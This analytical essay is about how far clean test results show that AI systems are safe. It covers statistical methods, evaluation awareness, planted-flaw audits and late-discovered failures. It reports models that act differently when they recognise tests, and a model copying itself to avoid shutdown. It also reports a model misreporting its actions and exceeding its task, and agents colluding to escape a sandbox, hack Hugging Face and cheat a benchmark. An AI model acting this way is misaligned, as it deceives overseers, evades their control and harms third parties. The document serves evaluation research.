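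AI developers can run far more tests at once than the engineers of 1993 could. Ten thousand copies of an agent, each doing hour-long tasks, could finish three million tasks in less than two weeks. Butler and Finelli accept that very high reliability is measurable when testers can run a system much faster than it runs in use. A rich developer could therefore run enough tests to measure a failure rate of one in a million, though a rate of one in a billion would still take ten thousand copies over 30 years.

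Littlewood and Strigini advised against building systems that need such high reliability from software. They mention a British nuclear guideline that barred engineers from ever assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from something else. A developer could do the same by denying an agent the permissions that would make a failure catastrophic.

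### Conservative Bayesian inference

An evaluator usually knows something about a system, but not enough to defend a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, she states only the beliefs she can defend. The method then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the lowest confidence after the tests, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains.

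For example, suppose she wants to show that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and all she can defend is a credence of 0.80 that it fails at most once in 100,000. The worst prior puts the 0.80 at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 0.20 just above 1 in 10,000, because an unacceptable system is most likely to pass if it only just misses the target. After n clean tests, her confidence that the system meets the target is at least

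$$\frac{0.8\,(1-0.00001)^n}{0.8\,(1-0.00001)^n + 0.2\,(1-0.0001)^n}$$

This is about 91% after 10,000 clean tests and 98% after 30,000. But if she could defend a credence of only 0.80 in the target itself, the worst prior would put 0.80 exactly at the target and 0.20 just above it, so close that testing could hardly distinguish them. Her guaranteed confidence would then stay at 80% however many clean tests she ran.

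*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes cases in which, after any failure, no amount of failure-free operation is enough to reach the required confidence. The failure rules out the possibility that the software has no faults. Few evaluators of a large language model could rely on that possibility even before a failure.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that deliberately cautious figures can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative". A developer that put worst-case credences into the release formula might hold back a system worth releasing, or prefer an older system to a safer new one because the older one has had more tests. The worst case is most useful for checking how much of a claimed confidence comes from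 the tests and how much from the prior.

### When tests are not independent

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests might be correlated and the prior evidence is weak, a conservative assessor can become less confident as clean results accumulate.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that an evaluator has 90% credence that a system fails once in 100,000 uses and that her tests are independent. She has 10% credence that it fails once in 1,000 uses and that her tests are all versions of the same test, so they pass or fail together. Her credence in the first possibility falls to 89% after 10,000 clean tests, 77% after 100,000, and below 0.1% after a million. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses should fail about ten times in a million independent tests, so a perfect record suggests that the tests are repeating one another. If she had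 also allowed for a system that never fails, the clean run would have supported that possibility too.

Developers often produce AI tests by varying a small number of scenarios. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 versions each of 100 scenarios, and all versions of a scenario give the same result, they count as only 100 independent tests. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate is then 3% instead of 0.03%. With a million uses a day, a 3% rate would mean 30,000 daily failures. Even a correlation of 0.1 between versions of the same scenario reduces the 10,000 tests to the equivalent of about 920 independent ones, which raises the limit from 0.03% to about 0.33%.

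Failures that users experience can also come in clusters. Once someone discovers a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, thousands of others can copy it the same afternoon. An average of one failure a day could therefore mean months without any failures, followed by a large number in a single day.

### When tests do not resemble real use

The rule of three applies only to the kind of use the tests sample. Littlewood and Strigini stress that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that engineers had no way to convert a result from one environment to another.

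An AI system can attack far more often in one test than clean runs of another would suggest. Five hundred clean runs of the honeypot test would have put an upper limit of 0.6% on the rate at which GPT-6 Astra attacks the honeypot. Yet in AISI's hacking exercise, Astra attacked outside suppliers in 12% of runs when its instructions did not mention internet access.

Engineers can load a bridge with twice the weight it will carry, and if it holds, they can trust it with normal traffic, because more weight puts more strain on the bridge. Littlewood and Strigini object that software usually has no single measure of stress to increase in this way, since it fails on particular combinations of events and not because of too much of any one thing. So even when tests are harder than real use, a model that resists a thousand elaborate attacks might still do something harmful when an employee gives it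 an ambiguous instruction.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

A clean test can still contain information about how close the system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this information to predict failures in samples much larger than those tested.

A language model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that it refuses once might get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a sample of n queries, p(n), rises with n, and that each tenfold increase in n divides −ln p(n) by a roughly constant factor.

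Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 0.1% probability, p, of eliciting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% probability. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5, when the number of queries increases tenfold. If the trend continues, −ln p falls to 3.07 for 10,000 queries, so the worst query has a probability of 4.6%. For 100,000 queries, the probability is 13%. A developer who saw no harmful answers to the first 100 queries could therefore still predict that someone in a larger group of users would find a query that elicits a harmful answer about one time in eight.

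The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in each sample. They had a model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to predict the worst of 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The researchers also predicted how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points for the worst case.

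A factor of ten is a large error for a decision about whether to release a system, and about a third of the forecasts would have been falsely reassuring. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because sampling many full answers to every query takes a lot of computation. The largest extrapolation was to a sample a thousand times bigger, whereas a popular model may receive billions of queries. Most importantly, Jones and colleagues assume that the later queries come from the same source as the tested ones. Their method helps make up for a small number of tests, but it doesn't help find flaws that only a new tool or a determined attacker would expose.

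### Simulating deployment

OpenAI researchers have tried to make tests more like real use, with the replay method that the company later applied to its employees' tasks with Astra. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had each new model write its own version of the last answer. An automated grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the results to predict how often each would occur after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated the method after the model came out.

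The predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale) and generally within a factor of two to five of each other. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where the two methods could be compared, the simulation was right 92% of the time and OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts were right 54% of the time.

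However, the simulation did not do better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The two models behaved alike in many categories, so this guess was hard to beat. The simulation did beat it in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour had changed, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about before a release.

The simulation's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and acts as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering could reduce.

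Their comparison of how easily a model recognises different tests is strong evidence that traditional tests do not resemble real use. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, depending on the type, and 5.38% of real conversations. The figure for simulated conversations was much closer to the figure for real ones. The clean results of traditional tests therefore come from situations that the model can almost always tell apart from real use, although a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it.

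The simulation will probably still miss very rare failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The method also relies on past conversations, so it may miss what people will do with a model that has new abilities. The main study left out business customers, the coding tool Codex and conversations with file attachments. Agents are especially hard to simulate because what they do depends on files and websites that change. But the researchers produced simulated agent runs that another model could not reliably tell from real ones when they had access to the original code and records of past tool responses.

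### A trial that found no effect

Testers can generate a million conversations with a model, but they can't test a million people when the harm depends on what people manage to do with the model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work relevant to making viruses. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a set of tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters.

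Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI either cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. They therefore don't show that the models gave no dangerous help.

The trial was planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would therefore find no significant difference about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if AI had no effect. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely, and learned only that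 the difference was not significant, should still think there is about a 40% chance that AI doubled the odds.

The detailed results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues chose to analyze the tasks together, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is reasonable evidence against a fivefold increase, but a twofold increase remains quite possible.

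The participants may also have got less out of the models than practised users would. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and more capable models have come out since. A developer could cite the trial as evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what beginners could do in a lab, but not as evidence that a model released in late 2026 gives beginners no significant help.

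## Can tests tell a safe system from one that only behaves well when tested?

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 included an assessment of whether the model was hiding its goals or deceiving its developers. The blogger nostalgebraist asked whether a deceptive model would have produced the same results. The blogger strongly doubted that Opus 4 was deceptive, but found very little in the 120-page card to support that doubt.

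The question is about a likelihood ratio. Let S be the hypothesis that a system is safe, D the hypothesis that it behaves well only when tested, and E the clean results. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(D \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid D)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(D)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If both hypotheses predict the results equally well, the ratio is 1, and the results don't favor either hypothesis, no matter how many there are.

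One of the assessment's writers replied that the ratio was well above 1. The team had also tested earlier models and early snapshots of Opus 4, and a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up at some point, for example by misbehaving only in the most realistic tests. This is the right kind of reply because it identifies something that would be improbable if the model were deceptive.

The strength of the reply depends on how often such a system would fail to recognise a test. Suppose it misbehaves in a fifth of the tests it doesn't recognise, and a safe system passes every test.

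| Share of tests the system recognises | Chance that it passes 100 tests | Likelihood ratio in favour of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | About 38,000 |
| 90% | 13% | 7.5 |
| 99% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

An unsafe system might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Passing a hundred tests is strong evidence against this if such a system would recognise half of them, but almost no evidence if it would recognise 99.8%. That is discouraging, because GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all the traditional tests in Williams and colleagues' study of simulated deployment. More tests can help, since a system that recognises 99.8% of them has only a 14% chance of passing a thousand. But this assumes that the system is equally likely to miss any test. If it always recognises tests written in a certain style, running more of them adds no evidence.

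### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a general account of evidence on the demand that a test be able to expose a false claim. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions that data must meet to support a hypothesis:

1. The data agree with the hypothesis.
2. If the hypothesis were false, it would very probably not have passed the test so well.

In *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (2004), Mayo had already applied the same standard to tests that find no error. By that standard, the guard dog's silence in the Sherlock Holmes story is evidence that no stranger came only if the dog reliably barks at strangers.

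In simple cases, severity and the likelihood ratio lead to the same conclusion. If a test catches a certain flaw 95% of the time and a safe system always passes, a safe system is twenty times as likely to pass as one with the flaw. But severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. Mayo argues that comparing likelihoods can make a poorly tested claim look well supported.

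This can happen when the comparison leaves out some of the possibilities. In an example Mayo takes from her critics, a single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the likelihood ratio is infinite in favour of the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white. But seeing one white swan hardly tests the 90% figure, because it does little to rule out 30% or 60%. A developer makes the same mistake if it shows that its results fit a safe system much better than an openly dangerous one, but overlooks the possibility of a system that behaves well only when tested.

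The other problem is selection. Suppose a developer keeps adjusting and retesting a flawed model until a version passes, and each flawed version has a 20% chance of passing by luck. Even if every version is flawed, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the first ten will pass and can be released with a clean record. Yet the last test, taken alone, still favours safety by a likelihood ratio of five to one, assuming a safe version would always pass. A Bayesian can reply that the earlier failures are evidence too, and should have lowered her credence in safety before the last test, but on either view outsiders need to know about those failures.

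nostalgebraist suspected Anthropic of something like this. Members of the team said that it was not a good description of how they had worked, but acknowledged that they had not set any tests aside until the end.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a propensity evaluation that is a good case for applying Mayo's standard. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Each of the 16 scenarios gives Beam a task and a separate, unforced chance to weaken a control over itself, such as a scheduled shutdown. Another model simulates the surroundings and grades what Beam does. Reflection AI ran each scenario 20 times. It discarded runs with an invalid setup, runs in which Beam never reached the decision or left too little evidence of what it did, and runs in which the grader judged that Beam had realised it was being tested.

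Beam never interfered with its own shutdown in three scenarios and up to 60 runs. By the rule of three, the claim that it interferes in fewer than 5% of runs in these scenarios has passed with a severity of about 95%. The claim that it interferes in fewer than 1% has a severity of only 45%, because a system that interfered in 1% of runs would have a 55% chance of completing 60 runs without interfering.

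These figures apply only to the scenarios that Reflection AI chose, and another part of the evaluation shows how much that choice matters. In three scenarios about continuing to run without permission, Beam committed a clear violation in about 30% of runs. Every violation came from one scenario, in which Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job and began copying itself to an outside workspace so that a copy could finish it. If Reflection AI kept about the same number of runs for each scenario, Beam did this in about nine out of ten runs of that one. Without that scenario, Reflection AI would have had about 40 runs without a clear violation, and more runs of the other two might never have revealed the problem.

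A model can also score zero because it doesn't notice the opportunity to misbehave. Reflection AI read transcripts in which several other models never considered copying themselves because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work, so their clean results are not evidence of restraint. If Beam noticed its opportunity in only 30 of the 60 shutdown runs, the claim that it interferes less than 5% of the time when it notices would have a severity of 79% instead of 95%.

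Some philosophers doubt that a broad theory can pass a severe test. Newton's theory of gravity passed two centuries of tests, but nearly all of them would have come out the same way if it were false and general relativity were true. Mayo disagrees with these philosophers, but the example is still a reason for caution about claims as broad as "the system is safe". Testers can severely test a narrow claim about shutdown in certain scenarios, but they cannot rule out the ways of being unsafe that would have produced the same results.

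It is hard to estimate how severely the evaluation tests the hypothesis that Beam behaves well only when it recognises a test. Reflection AI discarded the runs in which Beam seemed to recognise one, but this helps only if the grader can tell when Beam has done so.

### Detecting a test, saying so and acting on it

Evaluation awareness can mean that a model is able to distinguish a test from real use, that its output mentions being tested, or that it behaves differently because it recognises a test. Clean test results are misleading only in the third case, but much of the evidence is about the first two.

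In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than that developer's older ones.

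The scores depend on which questions researchers ask. Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately, because using the same questions for all of them could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08. The scores also depend on which models wrote the real transcripts, since every judge found those written by Claude models more like real use than those written by other models. Because a direct question may itself make a model think of tests, Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would recognise without being asked. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not check.

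Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 smaller open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* and found that 24 could tell tests from real use better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research. Training a model to follow instructions improved its score much more reliably than making it larger.

The researchers then used prompts whose format did not reveal their purpose. The best score fell to 0.622, and two models that had seemed fairly good at recognising tests did no better than guessing. Apparently they had been recognising the format of benchmark questions. This is only slightly reassuring for an evaluator, because if all her tests look like benchmark questions, a model that reacts to the format will still treat them differently from real use.

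A model may also recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites AISI results for two Claude models. When testers asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 detected 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, detected 45.5%. Yet the rate at which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who measured only these unprompted mentions would have thought that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

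Reflection AI compared how often Beam mentioned being in a test during its safety tests and during conversations with real users. The rates were similar, except in the tests of attempts to get around its safeguards. Such a comparison can reveal unrealistic tests, but Reflection AI warns that a model's not mentioning a test is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested. This also limits the benefit of discarding runs in the company's own evaluation, because the grader may have missed cases in which Beam recognised the test without mentioning it.

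Evidence about changes in behaviour is more mixed. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on 11 laboratory and household tasks. Each instruction sounds harmless but would cause harm in context, such as putting a Salmonella culture in a fridge meant for reagents. In some versions the model answers a question or writes a plan, while in others it controls a robot step by step. Where Alt could read the reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of the question and planning episodes and 6% of the robot episodes.

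For all three open-weight models, episodes were less often unsafe when the model suspected a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which produced most of the suspicions, 24% of episodes with suspicion were unsafe, compared with 39% of those without. Suspicion may have made the models more careful, but the type of task could also explain part of the difference. Models suspected a test more often in episodes where they only had to answer, and 21% of these episodes were unsafe, compared with 43% of those where they controlled the robot. Pooling the two kinds of episode could therefore produce a gap even if suspicion had no effect.

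Alt concludes that models' suspicion of being tested did not systematically influence outcomes. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected that it was in a simulated test, reasoned that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour bleach into acid, and did so. A model that thinks its situation is not real may behave worse in a test than it would in use.

Nayan and colleagues varied what they told the models, which is a better way to find out whether a belief about testing changes behaviour. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests in several versions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests in their original form, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real.

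Mentioning a grader made the models safer, but telling them that the situation was real made them safer by slightly more. The experiment therefore shows that such statements affect behaviour, but not that models behave well only for graders. The models that were best at recognising tests were also the least affected by these changes (correlation −0.79), so a high recognition score is not by itself a reason to expect different behaviour in use. These were fairly small models, though, and telling a model that it is in a test may not have the same effect as letting it work this out. Donnelly and colleagues describe similarly mixed results elsewhere. In one study, adding or removing the thought of a test changed how often models acted covertly, but in another it barely changed their answers.

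Developers can avoid part of the problem by observing a system in real use. Reflection AI has put Beam in charge of a vending business in its New York office, where it chooses the stock, finds suppliers and sets prices. Spending caps and human approval for bank transfers limit the damage it could do, and the company records what Beam attempts. But a vending business offers few opportunities for the serious harms that a safety claim is meant to rule out.

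### Planting known flaws

Evaluators can measure how good their tests are by trying them on systems with known flaws. One group trains flaws into a system, and another group tests it without knowing what they are. The share of planted flaws that the second group finds estimates the tests' sensitivity, which is the probability that they will find a flaw that is present. Software engineers call a similar method error seeding and use it to estimate how many faults remain in a program.

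Suppose testers find 15 of 20 planted flaws, along with 9 natural flaws that nobody planted. They have found 75% of the planted flaws. If they have also found 75% of the natural ones, the total number of natural flaws is about

$$\frac{9}{15/20} = 12$$

and about 3 remain.

This is only a rough estimate. If the tests found 15 of 20 planted flaws, a 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity runs from about 51% to 91%. The total number of natural flaws could be from about 10 to 18, which leaves about 1 to 9 still to find.

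The formula also fails when tests find no natural flaws. If the testers had found 15 planted flaws and no natural ones, the formula would imply that the system had no natural flaws, even though tests with a sensitivity of 75% miss a quarter of flaws. An evaluator who began with a credence of 0.30 that the system had one serious flaw should still have a credence of about 0.10 after the tests find nothing.

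A more serious problem is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. If testers are only half as likely to find a natural flaw as a planted one, finding 9 natural flaws suggests that there are 24 in total, with 15 still unfound instead of 3.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. People can only plant flaws they have thought of, and testers who have read the same research will tend to look for the same things. A planted flaw may come from a short period of extra training aimed at one behaviour, and could be more distinct than a flaw that developed over months of ordinary training. Testers in an exercise also expect to find something, so they may search for longer.

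Tests can also be good at finding one kind of flaw and bad at finding another. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors in medical answers and checked whether grading criteria caught them. The researchers argue that criteria are harder to write for some kinds of error than for others. For example, a criterion can catch a wrong threshold only if it names the exact threshold that the error changed. A single sensitivity figure could hide these differences, so testers should report sensitivity separately for each kind of flaw.

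Samuel Marks and colleagues published an auditing exercise of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the models that scored its answers during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which failed, was the only one without access to the model's internals and training data.

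Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but they all examined the same model with the same flaw. Even if we treat them as four independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The exercise is more useful as a sign that access matters. Outside testers of commercial models often have only the kind of access the fourth team had.

### Evidence from inside the model

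An evaluator with access to a model's internals can record its activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs. She can then train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise a pattern in them. If a probe could reliably detect that a model believes it is in a test, it would matter much less if the model's output didn't mention that belief.

Some results suggest that this is possible. Nayan and colleagues asked models to judge whether prompts came from a setting under their developers' oversight. When the researchers rewrote the prompts, one model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. But probes of its activations still separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.98), so the model had information about the prompts that it did not use in its answers.

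A probe that separates test prompts from real ones may be detecting some difference between the two sets other than the model's belief that it is being tested. To check this, researchers need to know whether the model recognised a test on each occasion.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to provide such an answer key. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to add a certain symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, while rarely mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using ten linear probes and two newer methods. They built all twelve on the original model so that none could learn what the symbol meant. None of the twelve predicted the symbol reliably.

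This result is discouraging, particularly because Donnelly and colleagues consider their setting easier than the real problem in several respects. But it comes from one model with planted awareness, and natural awareness might look different inside a model. The model also used the symbol inconsistently. When it was not told whether it was in a test, it used the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, but on only 5.0% of requests from HarmBench, a safety test. That was less often than in conversations with real users, where it used the symbol 14.8% of the time. The experiment therefore shows more about how models recognise exam questions than about how they recognise safety tests.

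Researchers can also change a model's activations, a technique called steering. An evaluator could use it to suppress a model's recognition of tests. A safe system would probably still behave well, while one that behaves well only when tested probably would not, so the result could help distinguish between them.

Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards treating prompts as evaluation or as real use. This changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while steering in random directions had no comparable effect. Steering towards real use made the model safer and steering towards evaluation made it less safe, the opposite of what evaluators fear. The study tested only one small model, and a larger one might react differently.

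Steering helps only if it stops the model from recognising the test. Otherwise, the model may behave well because it still knows it is being tested. Researchers can check this on a model with a known difference between its behaviour in tests and in use. Donnelly and colleagues describe an experiment by Tim Hua and others, who trained a model to write a certain kind of note in its code during evaluations but not in real use. Steering the model towards treating evaluations as real use made it write fewer of these notes, so the method worked at least partly on a flaw that was trained in deliberately. An evaluator would still have to assume that it works equally well on a flaw that arose naturally.

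## What had earlier tests shown before the late surprises?

People also discover flaws that nobody planted, sometimes after a developer has already taken its tests as reassuring. A late surprise is an unsafe behaviour or testing error discovered at that stage. Five well-documented cases between April 2025 and September 2026 come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's audit of a coding benchmark adds a sixth.

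| Where the flaw came to light | Case | What had seemed reassuring | What overturned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After release | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Automated tests and a small trial with users | A few days of real use |
| In internal use | OpenAI's long-running model, by July 2026 | The existing tests before deployment | Monitored use by staff |
| In the last tests before release | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Good results for its predecessor | Worse results in two safety evaluations |
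| In the test itself | Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | A validated sandbox, and later repairs | A security alert eight days after the break-in began |
| In the test itself | Anthropic's hacking tests, April to July 2026 | The belief that the tests had no internet access | A review of old test records |
| In the test itself | SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | Human checks of the problems | An audit by OpenAI |

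### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

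OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before releasing the model update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who talk to each new model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

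Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no evaluation in the release process measured it, so the good results on other tests were almost no evidence about it. The trial with users may even have favored a sycophantic model over an honest one, because people often like agreeable answers. OpenAI suspects the problem came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It used the same kind of rating to judge the trial, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing a fault in that signal.

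The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. The company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

### The long-running model

The internal model that OpenAI paused staff access to had gone through evaluations designed for models that work for shorter periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that when earlier models met a restriction, they would stop and return to the user. The new model often kept trying. Some of the earlier models' good behaviour had apparently depended on their giving up, which is unsafe to rely on when the developer is training models to be more persistent.

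In one case, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model quickly. It was told to post the results only to Slack, but the competition's rules asked for a public submission on GitHub, and the model made one despite restrictions that should have prevented it. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the new method, and several later record-breaking entries built on it.

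Existing safeguards also judged actions one at a time. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is useful evidence about the known failures, although the model did not always attempt the same thing in the replays. OpenAI later required an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra and similar models that could block a model before staff used it.

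The company published its account on July 20, 2026, and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access. The same day, its security staff found evidence connecting other OpenAI agents to a break-in at Hugging Face.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model so far. OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026.

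Internal tests showed that GPT-6 Astra's good behaviour had not fully carried over to GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's release in late September after the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, according to Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

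Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes progress on "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult, and a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. If that trade-off exists, the change that made the model more useful may have weakened the behaviour that had looked reassuring in earlier tests, much as with the long-running model.

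In this case the tests worked, since the surprise came before any customer used the model, though late in the schedule. Free Press Journal calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. It is hard to learn more from this case because the press reports do not identify the two evaluations or give the size of the shortfall.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of several models. It had turned off some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do. The agents were not supposed to have access to the internet or to each other, but between July 11 and 13 they worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. They did this mostly to look for ways to pass the test.

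OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. It had not foreseen that the agents would find and combine several unknown weaknesses in the supporting software. However, the dates in OpenAI's accompanying technical report show that the earlier evidence was not entirely free of problems.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
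|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | An alert that responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service | OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the known weaknesses |
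| July 7 | | Hacking evaluations resumed |
| July 19 | Unusual account activity | OpenAI investigated, and the next day linked its agents to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees and says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. This judgment is fair, but it benefits from hindsight. Security teams receive many alerts, and without knowing how many similar ones were false alarms, we can't tell how unreasonable it was to let the June run continue.

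The decision to resume on July 7 is harder to defend. OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but the repairs provided little evidence about any others. The agents regained internet access on July 8.

OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they weren't running on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. This estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI checked the monitors against a case it already understood.

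For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the break-in. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board, and that about 700 of these took part in the attack.

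ExploitGym itself contributed to the problem, because an agent given an impossible task can only fail honestly or look for a way to cheat. The benchmark's creators had already said that some tasks might be impossible. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The scores may also have been unreliable. Most agents on the board had obtained the correct answer by cheating, and OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how they had obtained it, so it could have counted cheating as hacking ability.

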